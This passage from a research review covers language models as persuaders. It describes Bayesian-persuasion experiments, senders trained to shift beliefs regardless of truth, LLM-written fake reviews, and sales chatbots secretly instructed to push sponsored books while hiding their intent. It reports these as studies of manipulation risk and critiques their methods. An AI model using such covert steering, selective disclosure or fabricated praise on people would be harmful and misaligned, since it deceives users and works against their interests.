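Cheng and colleagues tested such prompts on trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, whose published records run from 1674 to 1913. The prosecution is the sender, and language models play the court, which is the receiver. The models read the evidence in three rounds and decided whether to convict. When the strongest evidence came first, GPT-5 convicted in 87 percent of cases after the first round under the Bayesian prompt and in 26 percent under the cautious one.

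Most of the larger models changed their behaviour in the expected direction, while the smallest, Llama-3.1-8B, was inconsistent. Size does not fully explain the difference, because the much larger GPT-OSS-120B convicted slightly more often under the cautious prompt than under the Bayesian one when it saw the strongest evidence first.

Cheng and colleagues compared prompts containing equations with prompts containing persona descriptions. They estimated α, β and a threshold for conviction from the real verdicts in each of 446 court sessions, then tested seven models on ten randomly chosen sessions. Five models matched the real verdicts more often with the equations, by 4.7 to 9.1 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest gain, from 71.1 to 80.2 percent. The two Llama models did slightly worse with equations. The advantage may be partly circular, because the estimates came from the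 same verdicts the models had to match. The persona prompts used the same estimates, but only as general tendencies.

Researchers can also use simulated readers of this kind to train senders. Cheng and colleagues rewarded three small language models for raising the court's belief in the defendant's guilt from 50 percent, whether or not the defendant was guilty. GPT-5-mini played the court. Some senders practised only on Bayesian readers and others on a mixture of types. The table shows how many percentage points, out of a possible 50, they then moved readers' beliefs.

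| Sender | Before training | Trained on Bayesian readers | Trained on mixed readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.6 | 40.6 | 45.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 34.8 | 39.7 | 44.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 36.1 | 44.5 | 45.6 |

Senders trained on mixed readers shifted beliefs by 2.5 to 12 percent more than those trained only on Bayesian readers. All three did better than GPT-5-mini, which moved beliefs by 40.6 points as a sender without this training. In the examples Cheng and colleagues examined, the gains seemed to come from drawing causal links between pieces of evidence, anticipating counterarguments and handling weak evidence more carefully.

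We would expect mixed training to have some advantage in this test, because the test readers were a similar mixture. A second test used readers with the values of α and β estimated from the real court sessions. Mixed training helped Llama and Qwen much more there. Llama moved beliefs by 44.0 points instead of 25.7, and Qwen by 34.4 instead of 20.4. Mistral did slightly worse with mixed training, at 39.0 points instead of 41.9. In every case the reader was GPT-5-mini following an equation, so the experiment shows that senders can learn to exploit simulated biases. It did not test whether the same senders would move people further.

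The variety of readers also matters for safety testing. Cheng and colleagues had language models play a con artist trying to get money from another model. Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to pose little risk when its target followed Bayes' rule, but it often succeeded with other kinds of target, so testing only against rational readers would have missed the risk.

### Objections to simulated people

Simulated readers can match people's average responses and still be misleading about what changes people's minds. *This human study did not involve human subjects (2026)* discusses a comparison with 156 published experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects. Depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that had not been significant in people, and they tend to overestimate effect sizes. If a seller tested ten useless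 wording changes on such readers, most of the changes might appear to work.

Other problems are more specific to persuasion. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) cites work showing that relying on persona descriptions can be fragile, and research in which simulated participants were unrealistically accurate. Simulated readers who are too accurate will make a manipulative sender look less harmful than it is. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026) notes that language models reproduce human behaviour well in clearly specified tasks, where there is little doubt about how the information bears on the choice. It is less clear how a single hotel review of unknown origin should affect a reader's choice.

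The researchers who build these models also warn about misuse. Shapira and colleagues write that sellers could use such predictions "to manipulate consumers into inefficient trades", and they call for ethical codes, company guidelines and government regulation. Cheng and colleagues are most concerned about vulnerable people whose weaknesses a sender already knows. They recommend that researchers audit the simulated environments used to train senders.

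Errors in a simulated reader will probably do less harm to a seller than to a platform trying to protect its users. The seller can try a few promising pitches on real customers and keep those that sell. A platform that approves a seller because simulated customers did well would discover a mistake only after real customers had booked bad hotels, and only if it tracked how their stays turned out.

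## Language models that write their own messages

If a language model writes its own pitch instead of choosing an existing review, the number of possible messages is practically unlimited. Even with a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 10⁶⁰ possible 20-word pitches, although most would be nonsense. No program can test them all on a simulated customer, the way the tree search could test its seven reviews.

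The message can also be false. In the earlier example, a greedy sender could show a positive review for only 92 of 100 bad hotels, because the other eight had none. A sender that writes its own text can praise all 100. The game then becomes cheap talk unless the customer can check the sender's claims or stop buying after a lie.

In standard theory, the extra messages don't help a sender who can commit to a rule for choosing messages. She never needs more messages than the receiver has actions, so she could sell as many hotels by saying only "accept" or "decline" as by writing a full page. Better writing can increase sales only if the wording affects the receiver in a way the theory leaves out.

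### Framing as a changed starting belief

*Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) adds such an effect to Bayesian persuasion. In its running example, a clothing brand chooses a slogan for a new product line and a discount for each product. Every jacket has the same slogan, so a shopper can't use it to tell which jackets are well made. Discounts vary from jacket to jacket, and a shopper can learn from past sales what a large discount usually means.

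The slogan is the framing, *c*. It gives the receiver a starting belief μ_c, which may differ from the true frequencies μ₀. The discounts are signals, and the sender commits to a rule π(*s*|ω), the probability of sending signal *s* when the state of the world is ω. After seeing the signal, the receiver believes

μ_c(ω|*s*) = μ_c(ω) π(*s*|ω) / Σ_ω′ μ_c(ω′) π(*s*|ω′)

This is Bayes' rule, starting from μ_c instead of μ₀. The sender picks the slogan before she learns the state. She can't choose its effect, because that depends on the receiver and on social norms.

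A word like "stunning" is a signal if a travel agent uses it only for good hotels, and framing if she uses it for every hotel. A customer who has received a single message can't tell which it is.

A small change in the starting belief can have a large effect, as the earlier example with 200 hotels shows. Half of the hotels are good, and the receiver accepts a hotel if he is at least 60 percent confident that it is good. Suppose the sender has committed to recommending every good hotel and three in four of the bad ones. A receiver who starts at 50 percent is 57 percent confident after a recommendation, so he declines. If a slogan raises his starting belief to 53 percent, a recommendation raises it to just above 60 percent, and he accepts. The sender now sells 175 hotels instead of none. The receiver has interpreted her recommendations correctly, but only 57 percent of the hotels he accepts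 are good, so he loses an average of 0.07 points per hotel.

Dütting and colleagues give a more extreme case with a prosecutor and a judge. The prosecutor recommends convicting every guilty defendant and half of the innocent. If the judge starts with a 33 percent belief in guilt, she acquits everyone. If framing raises this to 33⅓ percent, she convicts about two thirds of defendants. (The paper swaps the guilty and the innocent when it describes the prosecutor's rule, but its figures are right for this version.)

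These jumps disappear if the sender can adjust her rule to suit the slogan, and sales then rise gradually with the receiver's starting belief. With a receiver who starts at 50 percent, she can sell 167 hotels, as before. At 53 percent she can sell 175, and at 60 percent she can recommend and sell all 200.

Dütting and colleagues prove that both patterns hold generally. With a fixed rule, the sender's payoff almost always jumps at some starting beliefs, provided there is a signal that she might send in every state. If she can choose the best rule for each starting belief, her payoff changes continuously as long as the receiver thinks every state is possible. Suppose a seller uses a language model to guess how customers will react to a slogan. Under a fixed rule, she could lose all her sales because of a tiny error in the guess. If she designs the rule and the slogan together and leaves a small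 safety margin, she loses little from a small error.

The two problems also differ in how hard they are to solve. Finding even a nearly optimal starting belief for a fixed rule is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently. Choosing the belief and the rule together allows faster approximate methods, and an efficient exact method exists if the sender cares only about the receiver's action and can induce any belief. This can be easy in the hotel case because the sender would only need to find wording that makes customers 60 percent confident and then recommend everything. In practice, the hard part would be finding that wording.

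Framing may work by changing beliefs. Dütting and colleagues cite experiments in which people played the same game differently depending on whether it was called the "Community Game" or the "Stock Market Game". The experimenters argued that the name changed what people expected of each other, not what they wanted.

However, the model's receiver knows exactly how discounts relate to quality but never asks why the brand chose its slogan. If he did, he would realize that the brand would use the same slogan whatever he was looking at, and his belief wouldn't change. Real shoppers may also be sophisticated about discounts and credulous about slogans, because they have more practice at interpreting discounts.

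Dütting and colleagues used a language model to search for an effective slogan and product description for a fictional outdoor brand. GPT-5.2 estimated what style-conscious customers would believe after reading each version, and an optimisation program calculated the best discounts for those beliefs. Another language model scored the text's truthfulness from 0 to 1. The writing model received the brand's expected payoff multiplied by this score, along with comments, and tried again. Starting from text that the real brand Patagonia uses, both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 found versions with higher scores, but Claude made bolder changes and did better.

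People took part only in a check on the belief estimates. Fifty-five participants read Patagonia's text and judged which of two kinds of product, such as "chic and durable" or "chic and not durable", the target customer would think more likely. Their answers implied beliefs close to GPT-5.2's estimates. Claude ranked the four kinds of product in the same order as the participants did, but its probabilities were less accurate.

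This check covered only one text, and only GPT-5.2 judged the effect of the improved texts. A writer that keeps the highest-scoring option will, like the tree search, tend to keep one whose effect its model of the reader overestimates.

### Putting the sender's rule into words

In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) use whole documents as signals. In one of their games, a professor reads a description of a student and writes a recommendation letter. An employer then reads the letter and decides whether to hire the student. Language models play both roles.

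Because there are far too many possible letters to compare, Li and colleagues treat the instructions given to each model as its strategy. For example, an instruction might set how much detail the letter gives about the student's background. The search for good strategies works roughly as follows:

1. Each side starts with a few sets of instructions.
2. The models play the game with different pairings of instructions, and the results fill a table of payoffs.
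3. A program finds an equilibrium of this table, which may mix several sets of instructions for each side.
4. Each side looks for new instructions that do better against the other side's mixture and adds them to its collection. The process then returns to step 2 until neither side can improve.

Li and colleagues report that this approach reproduces known solutions in classic examples and finds effective strategies in games with richer text and several stages. Since language models made the hiring decisions, these results don't show how a human employer would respond to the letters.

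Li and colleagues write the professor's rule into the employer's instructions as a substitute for his commitment. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) objects that the receiver must then know the rule before the conversation starts, which is unrealistic in ordinary dialogue. It instead has the sender describe her own honesty as part of the pitch.

In their used-car example, the seller tells the buyer to assume that if the car is bad, there is an 80 percent chance she is lying about it. She then says the car is good. A buyer who believes the 80 percent figure expects her to say this about every good car and 80 percent of bad ones. If he initially thought the car had a 50 percent chance of being good, he can calculate that the chance is now 0.5/0.9, or 56 percent. The seller also explains this calculation and tells the buyer why he should accept.

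In the setup of He and colleagues, the seller picks the 80 percent figure because it persuades most while still leaving the receiver willing to accept, not because it is accurate. In the hotel example, she would claim to lie about two in three bad hotels, because that leaves the receiver exactly 60 percent confident.

But announcing a figure does not replace commitment, because nothing ensures that the figure is true. A sender who lies about every bad hotel could make the same announcement, and a receiver who understood her motives would ignore it. The method works only on someone who believes what the sender says about her own honesty. Admitting to some lies may make her easier to believe, since it sounds candid.

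Language models were often persuaded by it. He and colleagues compared two ordinary approaches with two versions of the method, one that uses explicit calculations and one that gives the same reasoning in everyday language. The table shows how often model receivers accepted in 1,000 scenarios with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the sender.

| Sender's approach | Sender knows the receiver's beliefs and payoffs | Sender has to infer them |
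|---|---|---|
| Account of its honesty, with calculations | 98% | 89% |
| Account of its honesty, in everyday language | 85% | 98% |
| Simple persuasion | 21% | 62% |
| Emotional appeals and other rhetoric | 38% | 74% |

The calculations seem to persuade partly because they look authoritative. In a further test, He and colleagues replaced the correct calculation with an incorrect one or one unrelated to the decision. Receivers with knowledge of Bayesian persuasion accepted 80 percent of the time with the correct calculation, 75 percent with the unrelated one and 56 percent with the incorrect one. Without this knowledge, the figures were 55, 47 and 26 percent. The receivers apparently detected many of the errors, but the unrelated calculation persuaded them almost as often as the correct one.

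The everyday version has a different problem. Its fluent pitch made receivers almost indifferent to how much they could lose. When He and colleagues tripled the receiver's loss from a bad outcome, acceptance fell from 96 to 31 percent for the version with calculations, but only from 58 to 50 percent for the everyday version. They describe this as robustness, which is accurate only from the sender's point of view.

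Twenty-five AI researchers also compared messages in pairs without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred the messages with an account of the sender's honesty 63 percent of the time. Some commented that the calculations gave "a sense of authority" even if readers hadn't fully checked them. The researchers judged how persuasive the messages were but made no decisions based on them, so the acceptance rates above apply only to language models.

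### A seller with a reputation

A sender who can't commit may still tell the truth to protect future sales. *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) studies this in a 20-round game between a seller and a buyer. In each round, the seller learns whether a new product is good or bad and sends a message, and the buyer decides whether to buy it at a fixed price. The seller earns 1 for each sale. If the price is also 1, a buyer who values a good product at *v* gains *v* − 1 by buying one and loses 1 by buying a bad one.

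Seven parameters define the game, and their values combine into 360 versions:

| Parameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Chance that a product is good (*p*) | 1/3, 1/2 or 4/5 |
| Value of a good product, as a multiple of its price (*v*) | 1.2, 1.25, 2, 3 or 4 |
| Price | $100, $10,000 or $1 million |
| Rounds | 20 |
| Whether the seller knows *v* | Yes or no |
| Messages | Binary or free text |
| Buyer | Long-lived or one-round |

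A long-lived buyer plays all 20 rounds and remembers everything that happened. A one-round buyer cares only about the current purchase. A new one arrives each round and sees how often earlier buyers bought and how often they got a bad product. Shapira and colleagues cite theoretical work in which such a record can substitute for commitment, because a seller who lies too often loses later customers.

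If the game had only one round and no commitment, the seller's messages would carry no information in equilibrium. A seller who could commit would recommend every good product and a share *q* of the bad ones:

*q* = min{(*v* − 1)*p*/(1 − *p*), 1}

If half of the products are good and a good one is worth 1.25 times its price, the seller can lie about a quarter of the bad ones. If a good one is worth twice its price, *q* is 1, because a buyer would break even by buying everything. In nine of the dataset's 15 combinations of *p* and *v*, a buyer who ignores the messages and buys every product at least breaks even on average.

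Shapira and colleagues measure the share of good products that buyers bought, which they call efficiency, and the share of bad products that buyers refused, which they call fairness. They do not report how often real sellers misdescribed bad products. Fairness depends on the buyer's suspicion as well as the seller's honesty, so a buyer who refuses everything would give even the most dishonest seller a perfect fairness score.

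The comparison of text with binary messages comes almost entirely from games between 13 language models. The table covers sellers who know *v* and shows how each version differs, in percentage points, from the one with binary messages and a long-lived buyer. The margins of error are about 2.5 points.

| Messages and buyer | Good products bought | Bad products refused |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, long-lived | 0 | 0 |
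| Binary, one-round | −5.7 | −0.7 |
| Text, long-lived | −13.6 | −12.7 |
| Text, one-round | −24.7 | −22.7 |

With free text, buyers bought fewer good products and more bad ones. The messages apparently gave them less information, since greater trust alone would have led them to buy more of both. When sellers didn't know *v*, text also reduced purchases of good products, by 9 to 12 points. It led one-round buyers to buy more bad products, but for long-lived buyers the difference was within the margin of error.

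Standard theory does not explain this, since a seller who can write freely could still limit himself to two phrases. Shapira and colleagues suggest that free-form language adds noise, which makes it harder for a seller to build trust by being consistent. A buyer can quickly learn how often "yes" has meant a good product, but it is harder to learn what an enthusiastic paragraph means if the next one is worded differently.

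### People as buyers and sellers

People also played GLEE's games, always against Gemini 1.5 Flash. The plan called for at least 450 persuasion games in which a person either sold to the model or bought from it. Every human buyer was long-lived.

People did better than all 13 models in both roles. Shapira and colleagues report earnings relative to those of Gemini 1.5 Flash, after adjusting for the version of the game and the opponent. The scales for sellers and buyers are not comparable.

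| | Seller's earnings | Buyer's earnings |
|---|---|---|
| People | +20.5 | +54.8 |
| Best language model | +6.3 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | +28.3 (Mistral Large) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0 | 0 |

People might not have outsold the models if they had faced a more careful buyer. The only buyer they faced was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which earned less in that role than any other model. The adjustment for the opponent works only if a weak buyer helps all sellers equally, but Shapira and colleagues find that a model's results depend strongly on its partner.

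Human buyers may have earned more because they were more willing to buy, not because they were better at spotting lies. In their later study of simulated players, Shapira and colleagues used 90 of the games in which people bought from a model that wrote free text. They report 11.8 purchases for every refusal, so people bought about 92 percent of the products. The highest share of good products in GLEE is four in five. At that share, people would have bought about 60 percent of the bad products even if they refused only bad ones. If fewer products were good, they would have bought a higher percentage of the bad ones.

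Buying so often can still be profitable, because many versions of the game reward a buyer who accepts everything. If a good product is worth four times its price, refusing one loses three times as much as buying a bad one. A suspicious model could therefore avoid more bad products than a person and still earn less. High earnings in GLEE are weak evidence that people can protect themselves from a language model's sales talk. The models are also from 2024 and early 2025, and today's models would probably be harder to resist as sellers.

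### Training a language model to persuade

The studies so far relied mostly on instructions, but a developer can also train a model directly on whether its messages persuade. Cheng and You do this with a small sender, Llama-3.2-3B. The sender reads a contested claim and argues for it, and another language model then chooses one of seven positions from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support".

The reward is the *persuasion gain*, the sender's payoff from the receiver's final position minus the payoff it would have had without persuasion. The payoff depends only on how strongly the receiver supports the claim, so a false argument earns the same reward as a true one that moves the receiver equally far. Cheng and You base their framework on Bayesian persuasion, but their sender never commits to a rule that the receiver could use to discount its arguments.

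The sender was trained on about 2,700 examples from collections of human debates and arguments, with Llama-3.1-8B as the receiver. Persuasion gains were measured on 475 other examples, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Sender | One message | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B before training | −0.01 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B after training | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.06 | 0.44 |
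| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |

Training made the small model nearly as persuasive as one with more than 20 times as many parameters, though it still fell well short of the strongest senders. Being able to reply had a larger effect than training. Every sender in the table moved the receiver much further over three rounds than with a single message.

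The trained sender also became more persuasive with two receivers it had not practised on, so it had learned more than the weaknesses of one model. With one version of the training, its gain from a single message rose from 1.21 to 1.45 points with Mistral-7B and from 0.61 to 0.71 with Qwen2.5-7B.

These results also depend heavily on the receiver. Even before training, the 3-billion-parameter sender moved Mistral-7B five times as far with one message as DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama-3.1-8B. A persuasion score from a test with only one model as receiver could therefore depend as much on how easily that model is persuaded as on the sender's skill.

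Forty-five people read 149 of the conversations and assessed whether the receiver's changes of position were reasonable. Cheng and You conclude that the changes were mostly sensible in direction and size. But nobody measured whether the arguments changed these people's own minds, so the gains in the table are not direct evidence about human receivers.

It is less clear what the better senders do differently. Cheng and You find that larger models repeat themselves less in later rounds and interpret this as more strategic disclosure. They measure repetition by how similar the messages are in meaning, which can't distinguish strategic disclosure from simply having more arguments. A separate analysis found that small and large models relied on much the same tactics, most often evidence, credibility and the impact of a decision.

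He and colleagues instead trained small senders to imitate about 1,700 successful conversations by DeepSeek-V3.1. This raised the acceptance rate of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, from 51 to 95 percent in the version with calculations. The receivers were again language models, and the smaller ones tended to accept almost anything. Still, both studies suggest that a seller doesn't need the largest model if it can train a smaller one to copy a stronger model or practise on a simulated customer.

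### When a new model changes the rules

Sellers and buyers who delegate to language models must also choose a model, and the best choice depends on which model the other side uses. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, treat this choice as a separate game. They add a regulator who sets the market's rules, such as whether sellers may write free text. The regulator tries to maximize either efficiency or fairness, both measured as in GLEE.

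A new model can change the outcome of this game even if nobody uses it. Suppose a booking site allows free text, and a new model is released that would sell many bad hotels under this rule. The site switches to yes-or-no recommendations, under which every seller prefers an older model. The new model goes unused, but its release has changed the rule, so some participants gain and others lose. Shapira and colleagues call this the *Poisoned Apple* effect.

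They looked for the effect by taking every possible selection of GLEE's 13 models, adding one more and recalculating which models each side would choose. This gave 53,079 comparisons for each kind of game and each of the regulator's goals. In the persuasion game with a regulator who wants efficiency, the effect accounted for 18.3 percent of the releases that helped one side and hurt the other. The figure rose to 35.7 percent when the regulator could also ban one model, and so could respond to a release by changing more than the communication rules.

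All of these results come from recorded play between models, with no human buyers. The regulator in the calculation also knows how every pair of models would perform under every rule, which no real regulator does.

The percentages are probably less precise than one would expect from the number of comparisons. The persuasion results come from about 13,000 games across 169 pairs of models and eight sets of rules, or fewer than ten games per combination. The calculation counts any gain for one side and loss for the other, however small, so chance differences between a few games could make the regulator appear to switch rules. The comparisons also reuse the same 13 models thousands of times. They show that an unused model can affect a market, but are a poor guide to how often this would happen with other models.

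## Shoppers facing AI-written reviews and sales chatbots

Most of the buyers in the tests of AI-written pitches were language models. Other experiments have tested AI-written reviews and sales chatbots on people, in settings closer to ordinary shopping than the hotel game.

### Telling fake reviews from real ones

A seller with unfavorable customer reviews can use a language model to write favorable fake ones. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested whether readers can tell fake reviews from real ones. They showed 50 reviews of home and kitchen products to 288 adults in the United Kingdom. Amazon customers had written half of the reviews, and OpenAI's o1 model had written the rest. Participants judged whether each review was real or fake and rated their confidence.

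Before generating the fake reviews, the researchers analysed samples of genuine ones, which averaged 30 words and more than half of which contained a misspelling. The researchers then told the model to vary the length, make about five mistakes in every ten reviews and hint at memories of using the product.

Participants correctly judged whether a review was real or fake 50.8 percent of the time. They called 65.8 percent of the genuine reviews real, but also 64.2 percent of the fakes, so their verdicts barely depended on who wrote the text. Confident participants did no better than hesitant ones, and neither education nor experience with language models helped, though younger people did slightly better.

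Meng and colleagues cite a 2023 UK government study which found that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping platforms are probably fake. That figure includes fakes written by people. Suppose 10 percent of a site's reviews are fake, and the fakes are as convincing as the ones in this experiment. A shopper who ignored every review that looked fake would discard about a third of all reviews, and the share of fakes among the rest would fall from 10 percent to 9.8 percent.

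Participants mainly distrusted praise. The more stars a review gave, the more often they called it fake (star rating correlated with accuracy at 0.75 for fake reviews and −0.72 for genuine ones). This helped them detect positive fake reviews but also led them to reject positive genuine ones. Distrusting praise didn't help overall, because the genuine reviews in the sample had a higher average rating than the fakes (4.4 stars against 3.9). It also led participants to accept fake negative reviews, which a seller could post about a competitor.

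Seven leading models from early 2025 did no better than guessing on the same reviews. They labelled nearly all of them as real and caught only 9 percent of the fakes. o1 correctly identified its own output in one of 75 attempts. Most models tended to label long reviews as genuine, but the fakes were on average almost twice as long as the real reviews.

These results come from only 25 fakes, all written by one model about household goods. Carelessly made fakes would be easier to catch, but models have also become better at writing since then. Software trained to detect fakes may do better than a general chatbot. Meng and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which a trained detector succeeded at a task people had struggled with, but also work suggesting that detectors can fail when the model that wrote the text is unknown.

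Participants also judged who wrote a review. Authorship doesn't determine whether a review is true, because a customer can ask a chatbot to describe a real experience and a seller can pay a person to invent one.

### What fabrication does to the hotel game

The hotel game assumes that past guests wrote every review, so even a review picked by a greedy sender shows that somebody liked the hotel. A shopper can't infer this if the sender could have written the review herself.

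Fabrication also defeats the obvious remedy for selective disclosure, which is to show every review. In the earlier example, guests write positive reviews of good hotels 80 percent of the time and of bad ones 30 percent of the time. Suppose a hotel has two positive reviews and five negative ones. A receiver who sees all seven puts the chance that the hotel is good at about 1 percent. If the owner adds five invented positive reviews, a receiver who takes all twelve as genuine puts the chance at 65 percent, which is enough for him to accept.

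A sophisticated receiver would discount the positive reviews, but this also hurts good hotels, whose owners can't show that their reviews are genuine. If anyone can post any number of convincing reviews for free, reviews become cheap talk. Knowing how the sender selects reviews no longer helps the receiver much. He needs to know whether the writer ever stayed at the hotel, and he can't tell that from the text alone. Meng and colleagues therefore conclude that review systems now depend on trustworthy proof of purchase.

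### The eBook experiments

A shop's chatbot can influence people without invented reviews, because it decides how to describe each product. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured this influence in two preregistered experiments, recording their predictions and planned analysis in advance. The 2,012 participants lived in the United States and regularly read eBooks. Each chose one book from a real catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles priced between $2.99 and $10, and expected to receive it afterwards.

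The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books it displayed as sponsored. Participants shopped under one of five conditions:

- Search placement: an ordinary search page put two unlabelled sponsored books at the top of every ten results.
- Chat placement: a chatbot showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first and the original description for each.
- Persuasion: the layout was the same, but the chatbot wrote the descriptions. Its instructions were to push strongly for the sponsored book and never mention sponsorship.
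- Labelled persuasion: the chatbot also pushed the sponsored book, but participants read a warning that it would promote some products, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label.
- Subtle persuasion: the chatbot had to persuade while hiding its intent, so that participants would not notice any bias.

Participants in the chat conditions talked to one of five models, chosen at random: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B or DeepSeek v3.2.

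| | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Subtle persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

A shopper choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20 percent of the time. Placing sponsored books first had little effect, and the difference between the search page and the neutral chatbot could be due to chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised the share of shoppers who picked a sponsored book by 34 percentage points over chat placement. The instruction therefore changed the choice of nearly half of the shoppers who would otherwise have picked an unsponsored book.

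The label and warning were associated with a drop of 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. But the margin of error runs from a drop of 15 points to a rise of 4, so they could have had a sizeable effect that the experiment was too small to detect. The comparison also spans two experiments, because Salvi and colleagues ran the first three conditions in January 2026 and recruited new participants for the other two in February.

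Hiding the intent cost the chatbot more than half of its influence. It still raised sponsored choices by 14 points over chat placement.

Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models within any condition. Under plain persuasion, the rate ranged from 48 percent for GPT-5.2 to 68 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. With only about 80 participants for each model in each condition, even that gap was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the models may well differ. All five were clearly persuasive. The plain-persuasion instructions told the model that participants had consented to deception, and some models might be less willing to persuade people in the same way for an ordinary shop.

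### How many shoppers noticed

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then ticked the books the system seemed to favour. The *detection score* is the share of ticked books that were sponsored, and anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero. A participant who ticked three books, two of them sponsored, would score 67 percent.

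Under plain persuasion, 22.3 percent of people reported a bias, and on average 80.1 percent of the books they ticked were sponsored. Multiplying the two gives the average score of 17.9 percent. Most of the failures came from people who noticed no bias, and those who did notice usually knew which books the chatbot was promoting. On the search page, the few who reported a bias were right only 24 percent of the time, close to chance.

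The score for labelled persuasion is harder to interpret. These participants had read a warning and been shown the labels, yet 60 percent reported no bias. Some may have missed the labels, but others may have seen a labelled advertisement as ordinary advertising rather than bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the labels but didn't connect them to the chatbot's arguments.

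The wording of the question and the simplicity of the task may both affect how many people seem to notice. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier test in which a GPT-4 shopping assistant steered people towards one of two products. When asked whether the assistant had tried to influence their choice, about 61 percent of participants said yes. About 36 percent of all participants would have chosen differently if the assistant had pushed the other product, and the effect was smaller but still significant among those who had noticed the steering. The purchases were hypothetical, and the researchers had told the assistant not to lie.

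### The book or a dollar

Salvi and colleagues also offered each participant $1 instead of the chosen book. They then revealed the purpose of the experiment, identified the sponsored books and let everyone decide again.

| | Kept the book at first | Kept it after the debriefing | Keepers who switched to cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 33.1% | 31.8% | 10 of 133 |
| Chat placement | 30.3% | 27.0% | 14 of 122 |
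| Persuasion | 37.6% | 32.4% | 26 of 152 |
| Labelled persuasion | 38.8% | 33.8% | 23 of 155 |
| Subtle persuasion | 38.2% | 33.0% | 24 of 154 |

(The number of keepers follows from the percentages. A few people in each group switched the other way, from cash to the book.)

Before the debriefing, about two thirds of participants in every condition preferred a dollar to the book they had chosen, with no significant differences between conditions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created real conviction, because people who gave in reluctantly would have been quick to take the money. This is reasonable, but the books cost $7.40 on average, and in a pilot that offered $2, almost everyone took the cash. Most participants evidently didn't care much which book they had chosen, and people are probably easier to steer when they care little about the outcome.

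The debriefing reduced the share who kept the book by about 5 points in each persuasion condition. About one in six people who had kept the book changed their minds, compared with one in thirteen on the search page, though Salvi and colleagues call the drop modest. Some of these people had chosen an unsponsored book and had little reason to reconsider, so the reaction may have been stronger among those who had followed the chatbot's advice. The drop was just as large among participants who saw the label, even though they already knew that the chatbot was promoting some books.

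Delivery problems later forced the researchers to pay out the price of the book instead of sending it. During the experiment, neither they nor the participants knew this would happen.

### How the chatbots persuaded

Two researchers read samples of the conversations and listed eleven strategies the models used. Three newer language models then labelled every book description in the persuasion conditions, and a label counted only if all three agreed. The table shows the strategies with the clearest differences between sponsored and other books under plain persuasion. A figure of +65 means that the strategy was 65 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in the others.

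| Strategy | What the model wrote | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Positive amplification | Superlatives or emotional language that the catalogue does not justify | +96 |
| Personalization | A link between the book and the shopper's stated tastes | +65 |
| Embellishment | Plausible praise that nobody could check in the catalogue | +43 |
| Social proof | The book's popularity as a reason to read it | +33 |
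| Hard fabrication | Praise that the catalogue contradicts, such as an inflated rating | +3 |
| Active hedging | Warnings or caveats that lower enthusiasm | −55 |
| Understated description | Flat text that gives no reason to be interested | −42 |

The remaining strategies were unfavourable comparisons with another book on the list, unverifiable or false criticism, and presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality. The models used the last only occasionally, when the books carried labels.

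The chatbots rarely lied outright. Much of the effect seems to have come from how they described the alternatives. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average, while rival books got a few dull phrases or a warning. The warnings may well have been accurate, but a chatbot that mentions the slow opening chapters of four books and omits that the fifth also starts slowly is using selective disclosure, much like an agent choosing among real reviews.

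Salvi and colleagues compared conversations in which the models used each strategy to different degrees. Active hedging was the best predictor that a shopper would choose a sponsored book, followed by understated description and then personalization. This does not prove that criticising rivals works better than praising the sponsored product, because nearly every sponsored book received lavish praise, leaving too little variation to estimate its effect well. The models also adapted their tactics to each shopper, so a shopper's existing interest in the sponsored book may have influenced which tactics they used.

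The chatbots that had to hide their intent praised the sponsored book in less personal terms and described its rivals in almost as much detail. The gap between the sponsored book and its rivals in understated description shrank from 42 points to 8. Differences in the eleven strategies statistically account for a little over half of the drop in how often shoppers chose sponsored books.

### How the bookshop differs from the hotel game

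A positive hotel review is some evidence of quality even when a greedy sender picks it. In the bookshop, the software chose the sponsored books at random, so the chatbot's enthusiasm was no evidence of which book was best. A sophisticated receiver who knew this would ignore the enthusiasm and choose a sponsored book about one time in five. Nearly all sponsored choices above that rate are due to how the chatbot presented the books, so the experiment tests framing much more cleanly than the hotel game could.

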